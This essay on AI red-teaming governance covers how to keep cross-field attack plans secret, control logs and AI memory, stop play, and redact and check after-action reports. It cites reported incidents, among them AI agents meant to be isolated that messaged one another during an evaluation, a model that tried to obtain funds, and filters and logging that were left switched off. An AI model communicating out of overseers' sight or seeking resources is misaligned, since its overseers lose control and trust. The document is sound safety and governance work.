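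Access controls that are too strict can make testing less effective. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave trusted government red-teamers details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful content. Anthropic found that this helped them focus on valuable areas instead of searching blindly. This is a developer's account of its own project, but it makes sense that testers who know more will find more. Anyone who stole the same material would also learn how the safeguards work and where they are weak. A joint exercise can get some of the benefit by giving each cell full documentation for the areas it is testing and nothing about the other cells' areas.

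Vetting is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, follows company policy and keeps information secure. A check on an organisation may not cover everyone it hires. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

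Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, found no shared international standard for such access and described decisions about it as ad hoc. Their work, which Google supported, drew on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere. They recommend staff screening, need-to-know approval, session logs, rules for storing transcripts and a protocol for unexpected discoveries. These are proposals rather than descriptions of company practice, and they mainly protect the model from theft and tampering. They rate access to evaluation data among the types with the lowest overall risk, although they note that red-team findings could help someone get round safeguards. That rating is too low for a joint exercise, because the results may contain a complete plan.

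### Who may see what

The following roles are a working scheme, partly carried over from the classification rules.

| Role | May see | May not see |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The cell's items, notes and model sessions | Other cells' material, or the list of hazardous combinations |
| Cell leader | The same, plus the record of everything staff have sent to the cell | Other cells' material, or the list |
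| Controller for one cell | Everything in that cell, and the messages staff have approved for it | Other cells' notes, or the list |
| Senior control group | The list, and the record of what each person knows | Raw model logs, unless an incident requires them |
| Integrator | The list and every cell's results | Raw model logs, unless an incident requires them |
| Outside observer | The rules, every decision and the reasons for it, and any sealed file on request | Nothing permanently, but the observer keeps no copies |

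The cell leader is the person best placed to notice a dangerous combination, but can't see the list because it reveals every plan. The leader works instead from the record of what the cell has received, which is nearly as useful. If someone mentions an item that isn't in the record, the leader reports it without having to know why it matters.

Most of the control group don't need the list either. A controller who carries messages for one cell can work from a schedule that a senior colleague has approved. That leaves a senior controller and the integrator as the only people with all the information, unless the observer asks to open the files.

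Letting fewer people see everything lowers the risk of a leak but makes it more likely that a serious error is missed. In an invented example, each person who sees everything has a 2% chance of leaking it and a 30% chance of missing a serious error, independently of the others. Adding a second reader cuts the chance that everyone misses the error from 30% to 9% and raises the risk of a leak by about two percentage points. A third cuts the chance of a missed error to 2.7% and adds about two more points to the leak risk. A fourth would lower one risk and raise the other by about 1.9 points each, so there is no reason to add one if leaks and missed errors are equally bad. If a leak is ten times as bad as a missed error, even the second reader is barely worth having. Two or three readers looks about right for a wide range of inputs.

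The calculation also holds only if the readers make different mistakes. Colleagues who all want the same model to launch may well make the same mistakes, or agree to bury an embarrassing finding, so one reader should come from outside.

US rules for especially sensitive secrets include an outsider of this kind. Obama's order lets a few senior officials create "special access programs", but only after a specific finding that ordinary protection isn't enough. The number of people with access must be kept reasonably small, but it still includes the director of the oversight office, ISOO. An agency head may limit ISOO's access to the director and one colleague, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. The agency must also review each program every year to see whether it still qualifies.

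AI companies have begun to give outsiders access on comparable terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed a security incident at OpenAI in July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to work on OpenAI's premises. They planned two days there but spent six in total, because OpenAI invited them back, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR published a statement on whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

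An exercise could use the same arrangement, with the observer working on the premises and a published statement on redactions. Its weakness is that the observer has to be invited. METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An organiser can reduce this pressure by agreeing the observer's rights in writing before anyone knows what the exercise will find.

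### Notes, recordings and logs

In an ordinary morning, C2 can end up in eight or nine places without anyone breaking a rule. The second cell, which holds C2, discusses it in a meeting. Someone writes it on the whiteboard, and a colleague photographs the board with a phone that copies pictures to a private cloud account. The meeting software records the discussion, transcribes it and emails a summary to everyone invited, including people in the first cell, because the organiser sent one invitation for the whole exercise. A participant also asks the AI model about C2, which adds it to that session, the system's log and perhaps the assistant's memory, a feature that saves details from one conversation for use in later ones.

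Paper records are the easiest to control. Staff can hand out numbered notebooks that stay in the room and keep phones outside. At every break, the controller can photograph the whiteboard with a camera that belongs to the exercise, and staff can then wipe it. Each cell needs its own meeting invitation and chat channel. Staff should turn off automatic transcripts unless they have a use for them, and send any transcripts only to that cell's controller.

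AI tools are harder to control because they can combine items without anyone asking them to. Giving each cell its own session doesn't help if the assistant's memory is on. An assistant that searches a shared drive may answer the first cell's question from the second cell's folder, unless it has only the permissions of the person asking. A general question about how to avoid a delay could bring up C2, even if the person asking has never heard of it.

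Each cell needs its own account and storage, with memory switched off. Staff can test this before the exercise by putting a harmless invented word in one cell's files and asking the other cell's assistant about it. If the answer draws on those files, the cells aren't separate.

The test matters even more when the cells consist of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had messaged one another during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation.

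Experts disagree about whether to log what testers type. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs and regular review, since a log may be the only way to catch a dishonest tester. But UK AISI wants companies to be able to guarantee that they won't log its tests, because it has to protect the integrity of its evaluations. A developer that had seen the questions could prepare its model for them.

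According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flagged messages in contractor chats at Anthropic, so no reviewer saw those messages. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read the chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. A flag doesn't prove wrongdoing, and testers are supposed to ask about dangerous things. Anthropic could review the chats later only because the raw transcripts still existed.

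For a joint exercise, it seems best to keep the logs but divide them by cell. Each cell's log should have its own custodian and a deletion date, and no assistant should be able to search it. Opening two cells' logs together should require two people. When a government institute supplies the testers, it can hold the logs and not give the developer a copy. Staff should also find out which technicians could open every log. Those technicians are integrators in practice and should be counted among the people who may know the whole plan.

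### How to stop play

UK AISI writes and approves its experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before it starts work on a new model, because time is short once testing begins. Rules for stopping are also better set in advance, because people in the middle of an interesting discussion will find it hard to invent a rule for ending it. The procedure here is a working proposal and does not come from a developer's rulebook.

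1. Anyone may stop play, without explaining why in front of the others. They should do so if the cell uses an item that staff never sent, if the model links two fields in a way that nobody suggested, or if they feel uneasy about writing something down.
2. The cell's controller confirms the stop immediately. A senior controller who knows the full list then decides with the integrator whether play can resume. Neither of them should be responsible for launching the model.
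3. Staff collect the notes and seal the model session as it stands. Nobody deletes anything.
4. Every cell hears the same prepared statement: play has stopped, leave your notes where they are, don't discuss the last ten minutes, and expect news by a stated time.
5. Staff update the record of what each person knows and check it against every hazardous combination. They then restart the cell, replace its members or end its work.

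Deleting a dangerous answer would leave the developer unable to tell whether its model had made the connection, though participants may want to delete it and a nervous controller may want to let them. Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that require testers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Testers can do this only if someone has kept the evidence.

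A stop, like a refusal, reveals information. If play ends seconds after a remark about suppliers, everybody knows that suppliers matter. Staff can disguise real stops by adding routine ones in all cells at once. If a day has six routine stops and one real one, a participant who knows only that play has stopped has a one-in-seven chance of being right if they guess that the stop is real. The timing may still reveal which stop is real. A controller could wait for the next routine stop, but if these are an hour apart, the average wait is half an hour, which is plenty of time for a cell to finish a plan. Waiting makes sense only when the cell has already moved on.

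### A leak through the assistant's memory

In this fictional case, the first cell holds B1, B2, C1 and F2, and the second holds B3, C2, C3, F1 and F3. Staff have handed out the items as details of an imaginary company. At 11.20 the first cell asks its assistant how to shorten a delay, and the answer includes C2. The cybersecurity specialist doesn't recognise this detail, so she checks the record of what the cell has received. She doesn't find it there and calls a stop.

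Her controller halts both cells and reads out the prepared statement. A senior controller sees that the first cell now has both items in the combination {B2, C2}. C2 doesn't complete any other combination, because the cell still lacks F1, F3 and C3.

Staff next look for the source of C2. The company is imaginary, so the model can't have learned about it in training. The logs show that someone had set up both cells under one account, and that the assistant's memory had saved C2 from the second cell's morning session. Staff search the second cell's log for the four items it shouldn't have and find none. If B2 had passed from the first cell to the second, the second cell would have had {B2, C2} too, and F2 would have completed {C3, F2} there.

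Staff open new accounts with memory off and ask the first cell's question several times in clean sessions. None of the answers contains C2. The check matters for the findings as well as for security. Without it, the developer might have concluded that its model could connect biology with computer systems by itself, when it had only repeated what the other cell had typed.

Each member of the first cell then privately writes down how they interpreted the answer. The cybersecurity specialist has understood what C2 would do for B2, but the biologist and the finance specialist thought C2 was a mistake. Telling those two which detail matters would create an attention hazard, but without any warning they might mention it casually to others. The controller asks them to keep the whole morning confidential, without singling out C2, and ends their part in the mixed cell. The controller gives the cybersecurity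 specialist a full explanation because she has already worked out most of it. She spends the afternoon with the integrator, testing whether a clean model can get from B2 to anything like C2.

At 1.30, three reserve specialists take over the first cell with the original four items. The second cell carries on with its own new account. The exercise has lost about two hours and three participants because of one wrong setting.

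The case would have been harder if the combination had exposed a weakness at a real bank, since someone there might have needed a warning. Obama's order has an emergency rule that staff could adapt. To respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, an official may disclose classified information to people who aren't normally eligible for it. The official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly tell whoever originated the information, which remains classified. The exercise staff could similarly tell the bank which check to repair without mentioning the biological supply that makes the repair urgent.

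### Debriefing the cells

Exercises usually end with a discussion that brings everyone together. A partition between rooms that held through seven hours of play can fail in the first ten minutes of that discussion, because participants are tired, feel that the exercise is over and want to know what the other room was doing.

Starting with individuals is safer. Before anyone talks, each participant writes down what they tried, what the model contributed and any link they noticed but didn't mention. This protects the information and should improve the findings, because groups tend to dwell on facts that all their members already know. The controller then holds a separate discussion with each cell, with the same rules on notes and recordings as during play. The integrator reads the results from all the cells and puts any further questions to one cell at a time. These questions need careful wording,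 since "did you consider a weekly check?" would give away an item the cell never had.

A joint meeting can still be useful if it keeps to how the exercise ran, such as whether the instructions were clear and the interface worked. Staff should tell participants beforehand that they won't hear the full result. Some will be annoyed, and a few may decline to come back. If the integrator finds nothing dangerous in the combined results, staff can share them with everyone in a full discussion a week later.

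If all the specialists eat dinner together that evening, they will probably discuss the one subject they have in common. Each cell could instead eat separately in a private room.

Silence can also be hard on participants. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teamers, who have to think like attackers and handle harmful material, may suffer psychological harm, and recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. A participant who has helped to work out a frightening plan can't discuss it with a spouse or an ordinary therapist. The organiser should therefore provide a counsellor who is allowed to hear about it, and explain the restriction before people agree to take part.

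### After people leave

Accounts are the simplest thing to control. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for departures and a search for dormant accounts. One of their examples is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance open to anyone. The press report they cite found no evidence of malicious use, but the case shows how easily access can remain open after the work ends. Notebooks and devices also stay behind when participants leave. Obama's order similarly forbids departing officials to take classified information with them or have it declassified so that they can.

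The specialists will still remember what they learned. A biologist can't promise never to mention B1 again, because B1 is a basic fact of biology that next week's lecture may depend on. The confidentiality agreement should therefore cover only the relationship between the items. Describing that relationship would reveal the plan, so staff can keep the description in the sealed file and give each participant a telephone number to call before publishing or teaching anything that might come close to revealing it. Callers should get a reply within a few days, or they will stop calling.

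Participants should also keep the right to challenge a restriction and to report wrongdoing to the authorities, and they should know that they have it. Obama's order requires a secure channel for complaints about excessive secrecy, and allows sanctions against officials who knowingly classify information improperly, as well as those who leak it. A private agreement that punished only leaks would give staff a reason to restrict too much.

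Former participants need a contact they can tell if a stranger offers them a generous consulting fee for "that project with the banks". The control group should keep this contact available for as long as the restriction lasts. It should also keep its record of who has learned what for at least that long, because the staff of later exercises will need it.

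## Writing and redacting the after-action report

After the debriefs, a member of the control group writes the after-action report, which describes the exercise, its findings and its recommendations. Participants forget details over time, but a written report preserves them, and people forward reports to colleagues who never signed a confidentiality agreement. The writer can't simply leave out everything sensitive, because some readers need the sensitive details.

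### What each reader needs

To fix a fault, engineers must be able to reproduce it, so they need the prompts, the answers, the model's version and settings, and a clear statement of whether the model made a dangerous connection or a participant typed it in. They often don't need the plan. For example, an engineer can train a model to refuse a question about payment delays without learning which supply made the question dangerous, although whoever tests the repair will probably need to know.

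Officials have to judge how serious the risk is and whether the developer looked hard enough. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, for example, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. A developer can answer questions about coverage without describing an attack. But the office also asked for the prompts and for how a model had tried to obtain funds, details that are much closer to the sensitive material.

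Researchers want to check the method but often can't do so from published reports. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that benchmarks were the only biological-risk evaluations whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret. For other kinds, developers had published too little to show what the measured performance meant. A joint exercise is one of those other kinds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for disclosing the details. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six, though for one of those they published all 38,961 attacks.

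Even good reports are hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM. Each contained useful details that the other two lacked.

The public needs to know only which model the team tested, what kind of risk it looked for, whether the risk remains, and whether anyone independent has read the full report.

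### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biological safety evaluation into three tiers, each with its own audience. An asterisk means an item's tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
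|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; general scientific domain; outline of methods; participants' expertise; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; full methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; model enhancements\* |
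| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

A threat model describes who might attack, how and with what aim. Model enhancements are techniques, such as extra training or added tools, that testers use to improve a model's performance.

The tiers are precautionary, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if the results show that one of them has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. However, the brief also recommends naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix it. These recommendations conflict when a public model has such a weakness, and the brief doesn't settle which takes priority.

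Material can also move down the tiers with time. Developers may share a vulnerability more widely once they have repaired it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, trusted networks may learn that some model is exploitable, but not which model or how.

The Forum's experts did not reach consensus on whether developers should publish model enhancements. Many wanted them to, since a test result means little to a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried. The brief's table assigns "high-level" enhancements to trusted networks, while a footnote suggests that developers could publish high-level principles and the number of hours spent. Some experts also wanted more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to be able to check such a claim. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers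 may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

Publishing less detail about alarming results than reassuring ones makes sense for each report separately, but readers see many reports. If reassuring results come with forty pages of evidence and alarming ones with a paragraph, readers can infer the result from a report's length. A developer can reduce this problem by fixing the outline and approximate length of the public version before testing begins.

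The tiers still seem to be the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, since a copy of its *Publications* page that runs to 31 July 2026 lists no replacement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the nearest later document, describes an agreement among member firms to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers cyber and biological risks and restricts what recipients may do with the information, but it doesn't set out what belongs in a public report.

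### What the tiers leave open for a joint exercise

The Forum's tiers cover only biology, and a joint exercise also produces findings about computer systems and payments. Extending the table to those fields would be easy. Accounting for aggregation hazards would be harder, because the tiers sort information by type and these hazards depend on which particular items a reader can combine.

Describing participants' expertise can create an aggregation hazard. In a biology study, it is harmless and useful to report that the testers were virologists. But suppose a joint exercise reports that its participants were a biologist, a specialist in the ordering systems of mid-sized firms and a specialist in delayed payment checks. Each description could appear in the public tier on its own, but an attentive reader could combine them to infer most of the attack the team planned.

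Repairing a model removes the vulnerability from that model, so publishing the details afterwards is reasonable. But a plan made of four public facts remains usable with another model, or with no model at all. A 12-month limit on secrecy therefore suits the model's fault better than the plan. Staff should release the plan only if the gap it exploits has closed, for instance because banks now check payments daily.

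Trusted networks create a further difficulty because the same few experts and agencies receive everyone's restricted reports. They may be the first people outside the control group to hold all the parts of a hazardous combination. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum publishes biological material only after careful review by domain experts. For a joint exercise, experts from every field involved would need to review the material together.

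### Writing separate versions

One way to serve all these readers is to write a separate version for each. METR did something similar when it examined the risks from AI agents inside four companies. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own posts. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

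The rest of this drafting method is a working proposal. Suppose that, in a later test of the fictional whiteboard, the model supplies item L without help. The same finding could appear in four forms:

| Reader | Wording |
|---|---|
| Engineer | "Asked who sells S, the model gave the size of firm and added that such firms release goods the same day through system Y." |
| Cleared official | "The model linked a supply needed for a harmful process to a gap in commercial checks. A small group could gain up to a week." |
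| Researcher | "In 6 of 20 clean sessions, the model connected two specialist fields without a prompt to do so. Three experts rated the connection useful to an attacker." |
| Public | "The model sometimes connected specialist information in ways that could help an attacker. The developer has changed its safeguards and repeated the test." |

Drafters often protect a sensitive finding by replacing names with functions, so that "supply S" becomes "an essential input". This works when the name is the secret, but in an aggregation hazard the names may be harmless. A reader can still learn the plan from "An attacker could obtain an essential input and start work before the weekly payment check", even though it contains no names. The researcher's version is safer because it includes only the fact that the model connected two fields and how often it did so, not what the connection was.

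It is usually better to write the public version from scratch than to black out parts of the full one. Someone who starts from the full text tends to keep its structure, which can reveal the plan. However, a new summary doesn't show where material is missing, so outsiders can't tell what to ask about. A reasonable compromise is to add a short note to each section saying that a fuller version exists.

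### What headings, order and totals reveal

Reviewers have to check the report's headings, order, dates and bibliography as well as its sentences. A heading such as "Supplier size and payment timing" reveals that the two are linked, even if the section beneath it is blank. The findings may appear in the same order as the plan, and *Halperin* shows how dates can connect harmless titles to outside events. The Energy Department considered even the Livermore laboratory's reading list sensitive enough to withhold.

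It is easy to overlook that a published total can reveal a withheld number. Suppose a public report gives 12 findings that cross two fields, of which 4 link biology with cybersecurity and 5 link cybersecurity with finance. Staff have withheld the number that link biology with finance, but anyone can work out that it is 12 − 4 − 5 = 3. To hide it, staff must also withhold the total or one of the other numbers. If they remove the 5, a reader learns only that the two missing numbers add up to 8.

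The gaps left by redaction can also reveal information. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the files that hold a trained model). A reader could guess from its position that the missing appendix concerns security, but might be wrong. The page numbers don't show how long the original was, because the redacted appendix and the next one both start on page 100.

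Before release, staff can give the public version to a specialist who did not attend the exercise and ask what is missing. They need to choose someone they would trust with the plan, since the specialist may be able to reconstruct it. The specialist should have internet access and an AI model that runs on the exercise's own accounts, because a real attacker would have similar help. The draft fails if the specialist reconstructs the plan.

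### Tearlines

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they must warn people who lack clearance. In US practice, a tearline is the part of a report that gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying its sources and methods. The name comes from paper reports, in which the more widely releasable text sat below a line where the page could be torn. The Director of National Intelligence set out rules for tearlines in Intelligence Community Directive 209 in 2012.

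A joint exercise can borrow the tearline format but has to change what goes below the line. An intelligence tearline typically passes on a fact and hides how the agency learned it. A joint exercise needs to hide the relationship between the facts instead, because how the team learned them is usually not secret (it asked a model or a colleague). The text below the line should contain only the action that a particular reader can take.

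For the fictional plan, a bank could receive "Check payments of type Z every day", and the sellers' trade association could receive "Confirm the identity of new buyers before releasing goods". Each is ordinary good practice, and neither recipient learns what the other was told to fix. The bank may reasonably want to know why it should spend the money. If the control group can't explain, it may have to send the advice through a government agency the bank already trusts.

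Tearlines have their own aggregation hazard. A consultant who works for both the bank and the trade association could combine the two warnings and see that somebody is worried about both S and payment checks. Staff should therefore record each tearline as a release, like any other document.

### Three harmless releases

In the nine-item example, the combination {B1, C1, F1} is hazardous, but any two of its items are harmless together. Suppose three documents, written by different people over a year, each reveal one of these items.

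| Month | Document | Adds | Public already has | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Report on a biology evaluation | B1 | Neither C1 nor F1 | Release |
| June | Note on cybersecurity tests | C1 | B1 | Release |
| October | Paper on payment checks | F1 | B1 and C1 | Hold |

A reviewer who reads each document alone will pass all three. To catch the October paper, the reviewer needs a shared register of what earlier documents have released and to whom. The rule is to hold a document if, for some hazardous combination h and some audience a,

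h ⊆ R(a) ∪ N and h ⊈ R(a),

where R(a) is the set of items that audience a can already read and N is the set of items in the new document. In words, hold the document if it would complete a combination that the audience doesn't already have. In October, R contains B1 and C1, N contains F1, and together they contain the whole of h.

Staff have to apply the rule to every audience that will see the document. If the June note had gone only to a trusted network, the public could have read B1 and F1 after October, which is harmless. But the network could have read all three items, because its members also read public documents. Sending the October paper to the network instead of publishing it would not have helped, because the network would already have had the other two items.

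Staff hold the October paper because it came last, which doesn't mean that F1 is the most dangerous of the three items. Each item comes last in two of the six possible orders, so chance or the speed of a journal may decide whose work stays secret. Suppose staff rate the findings' value to defenders at 2 for B1, 3 for C1 and 9 for F1. If they hold F1, they publish findings with a total value of 5. If they had seen all three drafts in March, they could have held B1 and published findings with a total value of 12.

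The effect is larger with all nine items and four hazardous combinations. If staff release the documents in alphabetical order, they can release B1, B2, B3, C1 and C3. They have to withhold C2, because it completes {B2, C2}, and F1, F2 and F3, each of which completes a combination. This releases all the biology items and none of the finance items. With planning, staff could withhold only B2, C3 and F1 and release the other six, two from each field. Six is the maximum, because no single cell could safely hold more than six items.

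Planning requires someone to collect drafts and review them in batches. If reviews happen every three months and documents arrive steadily, the average wait would be about six weeks. Urgent findings can go out sooner as tearlines to whoever can fix the problem. Without batches, teams have a reason to rush out weak papers before another team's release blocks them.

Holding the October paper could also give its authors a clue. They know F1 and can read everything public, so a refusal gives them a reason to look for the missing parts. The control group could tell them why the paper is being held, if it trusts them with the plan, or hold several harmless papers for just as long.

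Many staff can have access to the record of released items, but only a few can have access to the list of combinations. Extending the register to several companies would be much harder, because competitors would have to show each other drafts. The Frontier Model Forum has built legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange among its members, but its 2026 brief doesn't describe a register like this one. A register also can't stop an unrelated researcher from publishing F1. If that happens, staff can only record that F1 is public and recheck their planned releases.

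### What the law lets a developer remove

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish certain safety documents, but lets them make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the concerns behind it permit, and keep the redacted information for five years.

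Redacting a hazardous combination of information fits fairly naturally under public safety, but embarrassment isn't a permitted reason for redaction. The rule applies to documents that the Act requires, so it covers an exercise only when the developer uses the results in one of them. Writing a private after-action report doesn't in itself oblige the developer to publish it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" to published safety protocols for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. It also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Many summaries describe the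 original bill, so developers should work from the amended text.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a full model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They also publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

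The European code separates the regulator's version from the public one, which suits a joint exercise. However, these redaction rules are written for one developer's documents and include no test for what three documents reveal in combination, so a developer could follow all of them and still release F1 in October.

### How an outsider can check the redactions

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text was dangerous, but someone who has both versions can check. METR has done this check for Anthropic more than once.

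The first case was Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that an AI model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. METR received the full and redacted versions and asked what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reasons for removing it were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

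METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions relatively small and justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nobody had silently changed the rest. METR recommended one improvement, which was to summarize the redacted explanation of why Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between certain models, because that explanation mattered for METR's own conclusions. Anthropic added a summary that described the kind of evidence without giving the figures.

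METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat without giving the public much more information about the risk, but that part of one passage could have been public.

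A reviewer who compares the redacted report with the full one can find only what someone removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and some answers led METR to downgrade or drop its criticisms. In one answer, the company disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments had failed for 4% of them. That figure was never in the report, so leaving it out was not a redaction. METR published it but did not review whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in the report. Because a writer can hide a finding by leaving it out of both versions, an exercise's reviewer should see the cells' notes as well as the full report.

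The reviewer of a joint exercise also needs the register. Without it, nobody outside the control group can confirm that F1 was dangerous in October, because F1 looks harmless even in the full report. Dividing the review among several people is therefore risky. According to a news report on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic's updated policy lets several outside reviewers share the reading of unredacted material. That limits what each reviewer learns, but if one reads the biology and another reads the payments, neither can judge a redaction that depends on the link between them.

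Reviewers can also publish a short statement about their own redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with one, saying that no withheld information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For METR's earlier report on GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed what was missing in three lines, without revealing anything hazardous. The missing material was details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

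### When secrecy hides weak work

Outsiders can't criticise what a writer withholds to prevent harm. Feffer and colleagues accept that private red-teaming can be useful, but argue that offering it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". A developer could run a short exercise with poorly chosen specialists, find little, and cite information hazards when asked how hard the specialists tried.

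Some evidence suggests that detail helps readers catch weak work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but objected that the report relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR (2026) objected more strongly to another Anthropic risk report from February 2026. On the company's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and it accepted that conclusion only because of later evidence. If Anthropic had redacted its methods, public readers could not have judged either objection.

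The stated reasons for redaction deserve the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, says the full version contains proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". An unfinished analysis may well mislead readers, but that is a different danger from giving attackers a shortcut. Unfinished analyses are also where one would expect to find the weakest work, so an exercise shouldn't accept "preliminary" as a sufficient reason to redact.

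In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident from its latest risk report. The company had asked an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, to check the draft against internal records. The model, the only reviewer known to have objected, rated the incident among the most informative about Anthropic's models and argued that the report could have included an abstracted version. To its credit, Anthropic published this criticism, but it kept the incident secret.

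By then, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, the power to request an outside review of such reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not used that power. A review that somebody has to request may not happen when the results are most embarrassing, so an organiser should arrange one before the exercise starts.

Staff can also publish more about the method than about the results. Readers could recognise a weak exercise if the report said how many specialists took part, how long they worked, how many sessions they ran and who scored the answers. These details seldom help an attacker. If an exact number would help one, staff can usually give a range instead. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers justify withholding or delaying any detail. For a joint exercise, the justification should come from the written test for hazardous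 combinations.

Finally, the control group can make it difficult for anyone to rewrite the full report later without being noticed. On the day it finishes the report, the group can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from it. Changing even one word of the file produces a different string. When the restriction ends, or when a regulator asks, anyone with the original can recompute the string and compare it with the published one. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise somebody could test guesses about a short report until one matched. The hash can't show that the report was honest or complete, so the reviewer still has to read it.

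## Measuring and reducing the loss of realism

An honest and complete report can still mislead if the controls made the exercise too unlike a real attack. Attackers don't work in separate cells or wait for a controller to approve their messages, so a team that does both may fail at something a real group could do. The team may also succeed where a real group would fail, because staff made each step easier than in practice.

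### Realism for a particular decision

An exercise is realistic enough when more realism wouldn't change the decision that depends on it. If the fictional developer wants to know which biology questions its model should refuse, biologists can find out without experts from other fields. To decide whether to release the model at all, the developer needs to know whether a small group could get hold of supply S before anyone noticed, and answering that takes experts from more than one field. A bank considering daily payment checks needs to know only the length of the gap, and it hardly matters who found it.

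Separate cells lose several things that such decisions may depend on. The most obvious is cross-field discovery. The biologist mentioned the size of the firms that sell S only because somebody asked, and in separate cells nobody would have. Handover problems disappear too, because each cell usually starts from a tidy input written by staff, while real attackers have to use whatever their colleagues give them. Time pressure eases when every cell has a full day for its stage, since a delay at one stage no longer leaves less time for the next. Participants who see only one stage also can't change the plan, whereas a real group that finds a stage too hard can go back and choose another route.

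These losses bias the result in different directions, so staff can't correct it by adding a standard safety margin. Leaving out discovery and the freedom to change the plan makes an attack look harder than it is, while leaving out handover problems and time pressure makes it look easier.

Each of RAND's planning cells worked on a whole plan, so a cell's choices about the biology could help or harm its operations. If RAND had given biology and operations to separate groups, it would probably have missed these effects.

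### What three separate success rates can show

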